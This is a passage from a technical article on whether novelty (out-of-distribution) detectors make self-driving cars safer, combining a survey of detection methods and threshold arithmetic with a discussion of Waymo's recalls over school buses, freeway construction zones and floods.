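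Waymo's school bus recall may be an example of such a setback. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo identified the event through field monitoring, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The recall covered the software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the August release introduced the problem.

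The last step is to release the new software. Until every car has it, the fleet depends on the alarm. If the detector misses the blade, there is no alarm to follow up, and the company may instead learn about the scenario from a collision, a passenger's complaint or a call from the police.

### Henriksson and colleagues on the safety lifecycle

Henriksson, Ursing and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection as Support for Autonomous Driving Safety Lifecycle*, argue that developers need to connect machine learning quality measures to the safety lifecycle and show what each contributes to safety. They propose three uses for novelty detection: as an acceptance criterion for release, as an aid to choosing and expanding the ODD, and as a measure while the car drives. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* also identifies techniques for use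 throughout development and gives engineers several caveats.

A team could use the frequency of novelty detections as an acceptance criterion to help decide whether the software is ready, for instance by requiring fewer than one confirmed alarm per 1,000 km. The result would be evidence for clauses 11 and 12 of ISO 21448. A detector that misses more novel scenarios would meet this criterion more easily, so the team would have to keep the detector and its threshold fixed and check a sample of the drives without alarms.

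Using the detector to expand the ODD is more straightforward. Suppose a company that operates in Phoenix sends test cars to Denver, and the share of flagged images rises from 0.2% to 3% because Denver evidently looks different from the training data. Henriksson and colleagues suggest including such novel samples in training and development. However, once the training data include a few thousand images of snow-covered lane markings, a detector that uses these data as its reference may stop flagging such images, even if the car hasn't learned to drive safely in those conditions. Fewer alarms in Denver would therefore not show that the scenarios there are safe.

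Henriksson and colleagues suggest that a moving car should consider reaching a minimal risk condition after a sequence of novel samples. A minimal risk condition is a state that reduces risk when the car can't complete its trip, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder. Requiring a sequence reduces false alarms. If a camera takes ten images a second and the detector mistakenly flags 5% of familiar images, it raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour. If the car waits for five flagged images in a row, and the mistakes are independent, this falls to about one in 90 hours. The improvement would be smaller in practice because consecutive images look much alike, so mistakes tend to cluster. Waiting for five images also takes half a second, in which a car at 40 mph travels about nine metres.

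### In the car and in the office

The comparison below is between an alarm that makes the car react and a search through recordings from test drives.

| | Alarm in the moving car | Search through recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | A few seconds at most | Days or weeks |
| Computing power | Whatever the driving software leaves free | A data centre |
| Hindsight | None, only what the sensors have recorded so far | The whole drive, including what the object turned out to be |
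| Human review | Usually none before the car reacts | A reviewer can watch every flagged clip |
| Cost of a false alarm | An unnecessary slowdown or stop in traffic | Half a minute of a reviewer's time |
| People exposed meanwhile | Passengers and everyone nearby, if the alarm or the fallback fails | Nobody during the search; safety drivers and other road users during the recording |

Hindsight makes detection much easier. A blade 60 metres ahead is only a few pixels wide, and a car at 40 mph would cover that distance to a stationary truck in less than three and a half seconds. An engineer with the whole recording can start with the last image, in which the blade fills the view, and trace it back through the earlier ones. The engineer can also run a newer detector on old recordings.

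The two uses need different thresholds because a false alarm does much more harm on the road than in the office. If 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and each car's detector raises one false alarm an hour, there are 10,000 false alarms a day. In the office, these are clips that ten people can just about review at half a minute each. On the road, they are unnecessary slowdowns or stops, some with another car close behind. A company would have to make the detector in the car much less sensitive, so it would miss more real novelties. The search tool's detection rate is therefore a poor measure of how well passengers are protected.

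*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) reports a similar trade-off within single images. It examines three neural networks that assign each pixel to a class, such as road or pedestrian. With a detector that rejects unfamiliar pixels, the networks made far fewer classification errors on the remaining pixels but covered less of the image. During development, engineers can review a rejected patch later, but in a moving car the driving system must determine immediately whether the car can drive over it.

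Field monitoring under clause 13 combines features of runtime alarms and development-time discovery. The company has weeks to study each recording, as in development, but the cars are carrying the public in the meantime. A monitor that only records doesn't protect the passengers whose trip it records.

### Waymo's closed freeways

In 2026, Waymo twice had to deal with cars that drove into closed parts of freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives a detailed chronology for the June recall. Waymo filed this defect notice with the regulator on 17 June and amended it on 2 July.

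On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone, and five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events the next day. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had put measures in place, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction in a different way, by driving between the cones that marked a closure in the adjacent lane.

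Waymo had known since at least April that its cars could enter freeway construction zones, so the scenario, described that broadly, was in Area 2. If the known scenario is described more narrowly, for example as "the car overlooks a ramp closure sign", the cones in May were a new scenario. The April measures may have worked for the signs but left the car unprepared for the cones.

Waymo says the cars in the May events may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A novelty detector might help with the first problem, but it wouldn't correct the second, because a car can recognise everything in front of it and still choose the wrong lane.

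The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. Waymo described the remedy only in general terms in its first notice to NHTSA. According to the amended notice, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. The speed reduction resembles a novelty alarm with a fallback, except that the engineers had already identified the danger. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered a construction zone.

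Waymo started the updates on 16 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June, 79 days after the first event in Phoenix and six weeks after the events in the Bay Area. Construction workers, other drivers and Waymo's customers were exposed in the meantime. Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, said his car sped through a construction zone with the police chasing it (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

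The scenario would have moved to Area 1 if the remedy had worked, but Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to the recall documents that Rivers cites. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department points out in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May.

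If a remedy fails, the scenario is still in Area 2, even if the company's records list it as fixed, because its area depends on what the car actually does. The public accounts don't make clear why the June remedy was not enough. The cars may have missed the same cues as in May, which would mean the redesign or its tests were inadequate. Or the closures may have differed in a way the engineers hadn't considered, which would mean they had defined the triggering condition too narrowly. A novelty detector might have helped with an unfamiliar kind of closure, but not with a familiar one that the car still handled badly.

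Waymo filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November without a finished remedy, and kept its cars off freeways nationwide. Keeping them off freeways is a functional restriction under clause 8 of ISO 21448. A major advantage of such a restriction is that it works before anyone understands the cause. While it lasts, closed freeway lanes are outside the ODD and therefore outside all four of the standard's scenario areas.

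Waymo's cars have had a similar problem with school buses. NHTSA is investigating whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop them from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo's other November recall stems from a collision on 8 May at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to the account of the filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A crash report to NHTSA (2026) about an 8 mph collision in Austin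 in May, with no reported injuries, probably describes the same event.

Waymo began sending out a software update for this in mid-September, four months after the collision, and finished on 6 November. An alarm for unfamiliar images might have gone off when the officer first came into view, since hand signals are rare, but the car handled that part correctly. It made its mistake when the officer was out of sight and the junction looked clear, and a detector that judges each image separately might not have flagged that view.

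## How does a novelty detector decide that an input is new?

A novelty detector reduces each input, such as a camera image, to a single number called a score, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Most methods work this way and differ in how they calculate the score. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) uses an equivalent rule in which a low score means "novel".

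### Scores from the classifier's outputs

A classifier that sorts objects into classes such as car, truck and pedestrian first calculates one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits v₁ to vₙ into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class j = e^(vⱼ) / (e^(v₁) + … + e^(vₙ)).

The simplest score is 1 minus the largest of these probabilities. The idea is that an object from outside the training data should resemble several classes a little and none strongly. A wind turbine blade classified as 40% truck, 35% pole and 25% bridge has a score of 0.6, while an ordinary car classified as 99% car has a score of 0.01.

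But neural networks often give wrong answers with high probabilities when the input is novel, so the blade may also come out as 99% truck. One reason is that softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. The logits 12, 4 and 3 give the top class a probability of 99.95%, and so do 9, 1 and 0, although the second set is lower throughout. The energy score keeps this information:

E = −ln(e^(v₁) + … + e^(vₙ)).

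Some detectors calculate an energy score from a classifier's outputs, and a higher energy counts as less familiar. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives an example in which a familiar image and a picture of a house number have almost the same top probability, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

Neither score needs data beyond the classifier's training set, except some familiar images for setting the threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a version of the energy method that also trains the network on outliers, to widen the gap between their energies and those of familiar images. These outliers are known unknowns, since somebody had to collect them.

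### Distances between internal features

Before it calculates the logits, the network condenses the image into a list of numbers called features, which we can treat as a point z in a space with many dimensions. Similar images usually have points close together, so a detector can measure how far a new image's point is from those of familiar images.

The Mahalanobis distance measures this in units of the usual spread:

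D = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].

Here μ is the average of the familiar points, and the covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 among familiar images and another, unrelated to it, has a standard deviation of 1. An image 5 units from the average in the first feature has a distance of 0.5, which is unremarkable, but one 5 units away in the second has a distance of 5. Developers often calculate a separate average for each class and use the smallest distance. This requires class labels for the familiar images.

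The nearest-neighbour method makes no assumption about the shape of the familiar region. It stores the features of the familiar images, scaled to length 1, and calculates the distance from the new point to its k-th nearest neighbour z₍ₖ₎:

r = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

With k = 50, a single odd training image that lies near the blade in feature space can't make the blade look familiar. The method needs no labels, but the car has to store the training features and search them for every image.

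### Reconstruction error and density

An autoencoder is a second neural network that compresses an image into a much shorter code and then rebuilds the image from it. The developer trains it on familiar images, without labels. The score is the average squared difference between the d pixel values x of the original and the values x̂ of the copy:

R = [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (x_d − x̂_d)²] / d.

The autoencoder has learned to compress familiar images by using their regularities, so it should make a poor copy of anything without those regularities. But the blade is a smooth white surface with straight edges, and if the autoencoder learned to copy such surfaces from trucks and road signs, it may copy the blade well too.

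Density methods estimate how common inputs like x are among the familiar data. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve K on each of n familiar examples and averages their heights at x:

p(x) = [K(x − x₁) + … + K(x − xₙ)] / n.

The score is −ln p(x), where p(x) is the estimated density of familiar examples around the input x, so it is high where there are few of them. Estimating the density directly from the examples works when the input is a handful of sensor readings. When the input is a photograph with a million pixels, almost every new image is far from all the others, so developers train a neural network to estimate the density. A better density model isn't necessarily a better detector. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partly trained models could match or outperform fully trained ones.

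Autoencoders and density models learn only from familiar examples, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* warns that such methods need clean reference data. If a few blade trucks are among the millions of unlabelled images from a fleet, the detector may learn to treat them as normal.

### Recent work on vehicles

Several of these methods appear in vehicle research from 2025 and 2026. In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (2025), Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues compared two distance methods with two density methods on artificially disturbed inputs to a neural network that estimates an electric motor's rotor position from currents and voltages. The Mahalanobis detector flagged about 90% of inputs with the strongest random noise, but only about 20% of those with the strongest bias. A density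 method based on histograms flagged about 100% of the noisy inputs and 65% of the biased ones, but density methods need much more memory and computing power. Scholz and colleagues conclude that novelty detection alone may not be sufficient.

Researchers also use internal features to monitor software that finds objects in LiDAR data, the three-dimensional point clouds from a laser scanner. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to predict when such software misses a road user, which is a different task from detecting novelty. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen frame that should be flagged scores higher than one that should not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.617. A score based on the software's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.436, likely because frames with a missed object tend to be crowded, and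 crowded frames usually contain other objects that the software recognises with high confidence.

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) applies novelty monitoring to predicted trajectories rather than to perception. Other current research builds detectors on vision-language models. None of this research shows which detectors, if any, run in cars that carry the public.

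### Setting the threshold

A developer can set the threshold without any novel images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the steps for the nearest-neighbour method. The developer calculates the score of each familiar image, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and picks the score below which the desired share of familiar images falls. With 10,000 familiar images and a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 9,500th score.

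These images should be separate from the detector's training images. An autoencoder reconstructs its training images better than images it has not seen, so a threshold based on the training images would be too low, and the false alarm rate on the road would exceed 5%.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) presents it as an advantage that the threshold "does not depend on OOD data". This is useful because nobody has a sample of the unknown unknowns, but it also means that the developer chooses only the false alarm rate. The detection rate depends on how novel inputs score, and the threshold would be the same even if the detector missed all of them. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar images therefore does not necessarily detect 95% of novel ones.

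Scholz and colleagues instead tuned their thresholds separately for each type of disturbance, which a developer can't do for a disturbance that nobody has thought of.

### From frames to false alarms per hour

At ten frames a second, a detector that accepts 95% of familiar frames raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour. Suppose the company wants at most one false alarm in 100 hours. The camera takes 3.6 million frames in that time, so if we treat the frames as independent, the detector may flag only one familiar frame in 3.6 million, or about 3 in 10 million. Even at that rate, 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have a total of 100 false alarms a day.

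The earlier 10,000 images are far too few to set such a threshold. Even if the developer uses the highest score among them, the false alarm rate is still around 1 in 10,000, or three to four false alarms an hour. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 3.6 million requires about 10.8 million familiar frames without an alarm. That is 300 hours of driving, and more if the frames are not independent.

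The stricter threshold also makes the detector miss more novel frames. Suppose the scores of familiar frames follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of frames with the blade follow one with an average of 3 and the same spread. A threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of the familiar frames and 91% of those with the blade. A threshold of 5.0 flags only 3 in 10 million familiar frames, but it also flags only 2% of the frames with the blade.

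### Filtering over time

The detector can do better by averaging the scores of several frames. With five independent frames, chance variations partly cancel out, and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.45. A threshold of 2.24 then limits false alarms to one in 100 hours, and the detector flags 96% of the five-frame groups that show the blade.

However, consecutive frames are not independent, since a reflection on a wet road that makes one frame look strange is usually still there in the next. If every pair of the five scores has a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the average falls only to 0.92. The threshold then has to be 4.6, and the detector flags only 4% of the averages with the blade, hardly more than it flags with single frames.

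Waiting for five flagged frames in a row has the same problem, because the earlier figure of one false alarm in 90 hours assumes independent mistakes. If each mistakenly flagged frame instead has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the 1,800 flagged frames come in about 360 runs an hour. Of these runs, 41% last at least five frames, which produces almost 150 false alarms an hour. A developer therefore has to measure the rate on continuous drives and can't calculate it from single images.

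A more refined filter keeps a running total of the scores. It is a standard method from the statistics of change detection, a field that *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring* also cites. Each frame adds its score minus a fixed allowance, the total never drops below zero, and the alarm goes off when the total passes a limit. This can catch something that looks slightly odd for several seconds without ever crossing the single-frame threshold. All such filters delay the alarm, and they can miss a novelty that is visible only briefly.

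On real driving data, the gain from using several frames instead of one can be small. Yatbaz and colleagues used nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second drives with two labelled frames a second, to compare a monitor that used one frame with one that used four, covering 1.5 seconds. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the frames in which the software missed an object, the one-frame monitor raised false alarms in 81.8% of the frames in which nothing was missed, and the four-frame monitor in 75.9%.

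### Henriksson and colleagues on training and detection

Most detectors depend on the network they supervise, so their performance can change whenever the developer trains that network further. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues studied this effect with ISO 21448 in mind in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021). They first presented the work at a conference in 2019, the year the provisional standard was published. They argued that following the SOTIF process should lead to a requirement for a novelty detector.

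The experiment used two image classifiers, VGG16 and DenseNet, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Each classifier went through three training runs of 300 epochs (passes through the training data). The first run was plain, the second added altered copies of the images, and the third also varied the learning rate. The novel images came from another collection, Tiny ImageNet. The two detectors were the softmax score and OpenMax, which adjusts the classifier's outputs according to how far they are from the typical outputs for each class and adds an "unknown" class.

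Detection improved almost linearly with the classifier's accuracy. For the softmax score, AUROC rose from 0.81 with the least accurate of the six final networks (86% correct) to 0.87 with the most accurate (95%). At a false alarm rate of 5%, the share of novel images flagged rose from 21% to 42%. But AUROC doesn't always reveal failures at the threshold a developer would use. Three of the twelve combinations of network and detector flagged no novel images at that false alarm rate, although their AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86.

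In the epochs when the network was most accurate, the detector also missed more novel images than in earlier epochs. Henriksson and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that the network had begun to overfit, adapting to peculiarities of its training images and becoming overconfident about others. The other is that CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet share some classes, so some of the "novel" images were not novel.

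The extended study, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022), trained four networks for 200 epochs each. It added a third detector, ODIN, which slightly alters the image and rescales the softmax function to separate familiar from novel images. It also added two sets of outliers, one of house-number photographs and one of random noise. The table gives the AUROC of the plain softmax score, in percent, for the most accurate version of each network.

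| Network | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 86.7 | 95.3 | 99.0 |
| VGG16 | 84.9 | 89.3 | 33.0 |
| WRN-28 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 97.7 |
| WRN-40 | 86.5 | 89.5 | 83.8 |

With VGG16, the detector mostly scored random noise as more familiar than real photographs. With ODIN, the figure was even lower, at 5.5%. The straight-line relationship with accuracy held for Tiny ImageNet, but not clearly for the house-number images and not at all for the noise.

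More worryingly, AUROC differed by as much as 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and 20 points on the house numbers among network versions whose accuracy was less than a tenth of a percentage point apart. Poorly chosen detector settings could explain some of this for ODIN and OpenMax, but the softmax score has no settings and its AUROC varied as well. Nothing in the training records indicated which version would detect novelty better.

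### Later work on longer training

These experiments used thumbnails rather than road scenes, but other researchers have since found similar problems late in training. In *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), networks trained on CIFAR-10 seemed to get worse at detecting house numbers as novel after 200 epochs, while their accuracy kept improving. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) found that longer training hurt detection in nearly all its combinations of text classifier and detector, and that the false alarm rate worsened more than AUROC.

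In *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that the network detected novelty better partway through training, around epoch 60 of 100 on CIFAR-10, than at the end. They attribute the decline to the network memorising atypical training images late in training, which also makes it more confident about novel images. Making the network forget those atypical images recovered some of the lost performance.

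This is consistent with the straight line that Henriksson and colleagues found. They included many early epochs, when the network was still bad at its task and more training helped with everything. The later studies mostly concern the end of training, where Henriksson and colleagues also saw more misses.

Krumpl and colleagues found both patterns when they tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76%, the level reached by the standard training method. Above that level, it stopped improving and may have declined slightly, though the correlation was only −0.08. The decline was pronounced for some detectors and absent for others. How well a detector suited a network version explained 21% of the variation in the results, much more than the choice of either one alone.

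A detection rate therefore applies only to the detector and the version of the perception network that were tested. If a company retrains the network, the scores of familiar images will probably shift, so the company has to set the threshold again and repeat the tests.

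## Are novel inputs the dangerous ones, and does an alarm make the vehicle safe?

A novelty alarm makes a car safer only if unfamiliar inputs tend to be the dangerous ones and the car then responds in a way that removes the danger. A high detection rate doesn't guarantee either condition. Cars can handle very strange objects well, and they can also drive into hazards they have correctly recognised.

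### Four properties of an encounter

An encounter can be new to the model, unknown to the developer or hazardous, and none of these implies the others. The software can also perceive it wrongly. The truck with the wind turbine blade has all four properties, so it makes novelty detection look very useful, but other encounters have only some of them.

| Encounter | New to the model | Unknown to the developer | Wrongly perceived | Hazardous |
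|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car takes the tail lights for the end of a blade truck and drives towards the blade | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A carnival float shaped like a swan crosses the road, and the car waits for the large obstacle to pass | yes | yes | no | no |
| The engineers tested a horse-drawn carriage but never trained on one, and the car follows it slowly | yes | no | no | no |
| The software overlooks a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, a weakness that the engineers know from tests | no | no | yes | yes |
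| The software takes a city bus for a truck and keeps its distance, as the engineers have seen it do before | no | no | yes | no |
| The cruise control follows an ordinary car too closely because of an unnoticed gap in its specification | no | yes | no | yes |

A novelty detector responds only to the first property. It would probably flag the swan and the carriage, although the car handles both well. It probably wouldn't flag the pedestrian or the short following distance, because dusk scenes and ordinary traffic are common in the training data. The table shows that each mismatch is possible, but not how often it happens on real roads.

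Waymo's 2025 school bus recall involved a hazardous response to a familiar sight. School buses are common on American roads, and the car slowed for the bus but drove on too early, so an alarm for unfamiliar images would probably not have helped.

### Gaps inside the familiar region

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli use nested sets to describe what a machine-learning model covers. W is everything the system could meet in the world, C is the ODD within W, and M is the part of C that the model covers. M has gaps, labelled B, where the model makes errors because of how it was built or trained. For a level 5 car, which can drive anywhere, C is the same as W.

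The paper's example is a traffic sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it, so it lies outside M. The developer may also have chosen training settings that gave the best overall score but left the model unable to recognise one sign, which therefore lies in one of the gaps.

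Hodge and colleagues also count gaps in what the model learned as "out of distribution", but most detectors can't detect these gaps. If the training data contain thousands of pictures of a sign that the model failed to learn, a detector that compares new images with those data will not flag the sign as novel. Hodge and colleagues note that developers can wrap a separate detector around the model and tailor it to such errors, though these detectors often work for only one model.

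The map also leaves out how the car behaves. A sign that points to a museum and a no-entry sign can lie in the same region. Nothing happens if the model fails to recognise the museum sign, but the car may drive into oncoming traffic if the model fails to recognise the no-entry sign.

Hodge and colleagues warn against treating "in distribution" as a synonym for "safe". They found that some researchers use a detector's recall or accuracy to judge how safely it will operate, and they object that even a component that works correctly 99% of the time can cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%. They add that most research examines how unfamiliar data affect the machine-learning component, not what then happens to the vehicle. Even when a car handles a situation outside its operational design domain, the developer can't guarantee its safety there, because the safety case assumes that the car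 stays inside that domain.

They also point out that two things can differ greatly in meaning but very little in the features a model uses, such as texture or shape. For example, a lane under half a metre of water may look much like a wet lane to a camera.

### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) used image classifiers to test how much a novelty detector would help if it never made a mistake. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and argue that a monitor should flag inputs outside it, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. Unlike novelty, scope depends on the particular model, since two networks trained on the same data make different errors.

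The researchers used three collections of small images as familiar data and paired each with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained objects from other classes, three contained familiar images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained images altered to fool the classifier. Testing each pairing with two networks made 54 experiments. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that flags all of those and nothing else.

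Even this perfect detector missed many of the classifier's errors. In the 18 experiments with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the errors, and it did worse on the other two types of unfamiliar image. All the errors it missed were on familiar images, which it accepts by definition.

We can reproduce the effect with the accuracy that Guérin and colleagues report for one network. It classified 93.7% of the familiar images correctly, or 630 errors per 10,000. If we add 10,000 images of new classes, the network misclassifies all of them because it can only answer with classes it knows. The perfect detector then catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. When they strongly brightened the familiar images instead, accuracy fell to 55.2%. With 10,000 brightened images in place of the new classes, the detector catches 4,480 of 5,110 errors, or 88%, but it also rejects 5,520 images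 that the network classified correctly.

These shares depend on how many of the images are unfamiliar. Half are in this calculation, but a car in its usual city encounters mostly familiar things. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 of new classes, the perfect detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. The rarer novel inputs are, the larger the share of errors that happen on familiar ones. That trend also applies to cars, but the 14% figure doesn't, because driving software is much better than this classifier and can use several images of the same object.

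Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, and the results depended on whether they counted unfamiliar images or errors. One detector, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags whatever falls outside them. It clearly caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at catching unfamiliar images. A developer who chooses a detector by its novelty score may therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

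Leaving out the training images that the network itself got wrong improved this detector slightly. For one network, this removed 127 of 50,000 images. Across all 54 experiments, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were justified barely changed.

The experiment is several years old and used tiny images, but only a classifier with fewer errors on familiar images could overturn its main result, because the simulated detector was already perfect. Later work has adopted the distinction between unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with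 aircraft that land by camera, calls novelty detection at best "a rough proxy" for a model's errors. The weak nearest-neighbour result in the LiDAR study by Yatbaz and colleagues suggests the same is true for cars.

Errors are more closely related to danger than novelty is, but an error is not necessarily dangerous. Guérin and colleagues count every misclassification equally, so mistaking a bus for a truck counts as much as mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow.

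### Ceilings and crashes

*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, a novelty detector immediately raises an alarm, although ceiling colour has nothing to do with collisions.

Their method estimates how much the novelty matters for the robot's task. An autoencoder turns the unfamiliar image into several images that resemble the training data. If only the ceiling is unfamiliar, these images all show the same corridor with the same obstacles, but if an unfamiliar object is in the way, they may show different things in its place. A second model predicts the time to collision from each image. The robot calls for human help if the average prediction, minus a multiple of the spread between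 predictions, is less than two seconds.

McAllister and colleagues tested this on recordings from a small remote-controlled car. They trained the models on 53,018 short drives in one building and tested them on 29,138 in another. The table gives the percentage of crashes avoided when the car drives itself 50% or 90% of the time, assuming that human help always prevents the crash.

| Rule for calling for help | 50% | 90% |
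|---|---|---|
| Novelty score alone | 23.6 | 7.6 |
| One collision predictor | 85.3 | 50.7 |
| One collision predictor and the novelty score | 81.3 | 7.6 |
| Several collision predictors | 89.6 | 65.2 |
| Several collision predictors with reconstructed images | 91.4 | 64.0 |

The novelty score did worse than chance, since a car that requested help at random half of the time would avert roughly half of the crashes. One possible reason is that a wall just ahead fills the image with a plain surface, which an autoencoder can easily reproduce. Adding the novelty score to a collision predictor also made its predictions worse.

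Most of the success came from predicting collisions. The reconstructed images, which the method uses to handle novelty, added 1.8 percentage points at 50% and subtracted 1.2 at 90%, though they helped more with some of the other predictors. In a simulation with traffic cones that the models had never seen, the method's uncertainty rose when a cone came into view. McAllister and colleagues don't claim to guarantee that it will respond correctly to a new input.

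### From the alarm to a safe outcome

Suppose a car does meet something that is both unfamiliar and hazardous. Three things then have to go right. The alarm has to go off, it has to go off in time, and the fallback has to be safe in that situation. If the alarm goes off in 90% of such encounters, is early enough in 80% of those, and the fallback works in 90% of the remaining cases, the share made safe is

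0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648,

or about 65%. Of 1,000 hazardous encounters, the detector misses 100, the alarm comes too late in 180, and the fallback fails in 72. These rates are assumptions, but they show how little a detection rate reveals by itself. With a perfect detector, the share would rise only to 72%. If the developer instead made 95% of the alarms early enough, it would rise to 77%.

The calculation covers only encounters that look unfamiliar. If these are 60% of all hazardous encounters, the alarm makes 39% of the total safe.

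The developer also has to measure each rate under the conditions that exist after the previous steps. It can't take the detection rate from clear daylight and the fallback's success rate from an empty test track, because fog that hides an object also delays the alarm and makes stopping more dangerous.

Whether an alarm comes in time depends on how far away the hazard is when the detector first responds. Suppose a car at 40 mph approaches deep water on a wet road. It needs half a second to collect enough frames for an alarm and another half second to start braking, and in that second it travels 18 metres. Braking at a moderate 4 m/s² takes another 40 metres. If the detector first responds to the water at 60 metres, the car stops two metres short of it. If it first responds at 50 metres, the car enters the water at about 18 mph, although both cases count as successes in the detection rate.

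The detector's computing time adds to the delay. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer consider the longest time it could take, which is the figure required for a safety argument.

Immediate detection doesn't always prevent a collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child, who had minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected the child immediately and braked hard from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, according to Engadget's *Waymos in Atlanta and San Antonio keep driving into flooded roads*. The braking probably made the injuries less severe.

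The fallback is hard to choose because a novelty alarm doesn't identify the danger. A vehicle should stop if there is a blade in front of it, for example, but not when it is on a level crossing. Hodge and colleagues note that a car may need to treat a blurred road sign differently from a sign it has never seen. They describe FORTRESS, a research system for mobile robots that uses large pretrained models to generate a fallback suited to the situation. But FORTRESS accepts any fallback that isn't close to a known failure as safe, so it can still choose one that fails in an unforeseen way.

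### Waymo's flooded roads

The San Antonio flood is a real test of this chain. Waymo states in the defect notice NHTSA published that on 20 April the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

The car therefore completed the first step. The notice doesn't give the distance at which the car detected the water, but the car had time to slow down. That response was inadequate because a slower car can still drive into a flood. A better novelty detector would not have helped, since the car already had the information it needed to stop.

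Flooding was almost certainly known in the broad sense. The software could label a flooded lane as potentially untraversable, so its developers must have thought about flooded lanes. On the day of the accident, Waymo introduced "additional" restrictions for times and places with a higher risk of flooding, which suggests that it already had some. There had also been the earlier accident on 4 April.

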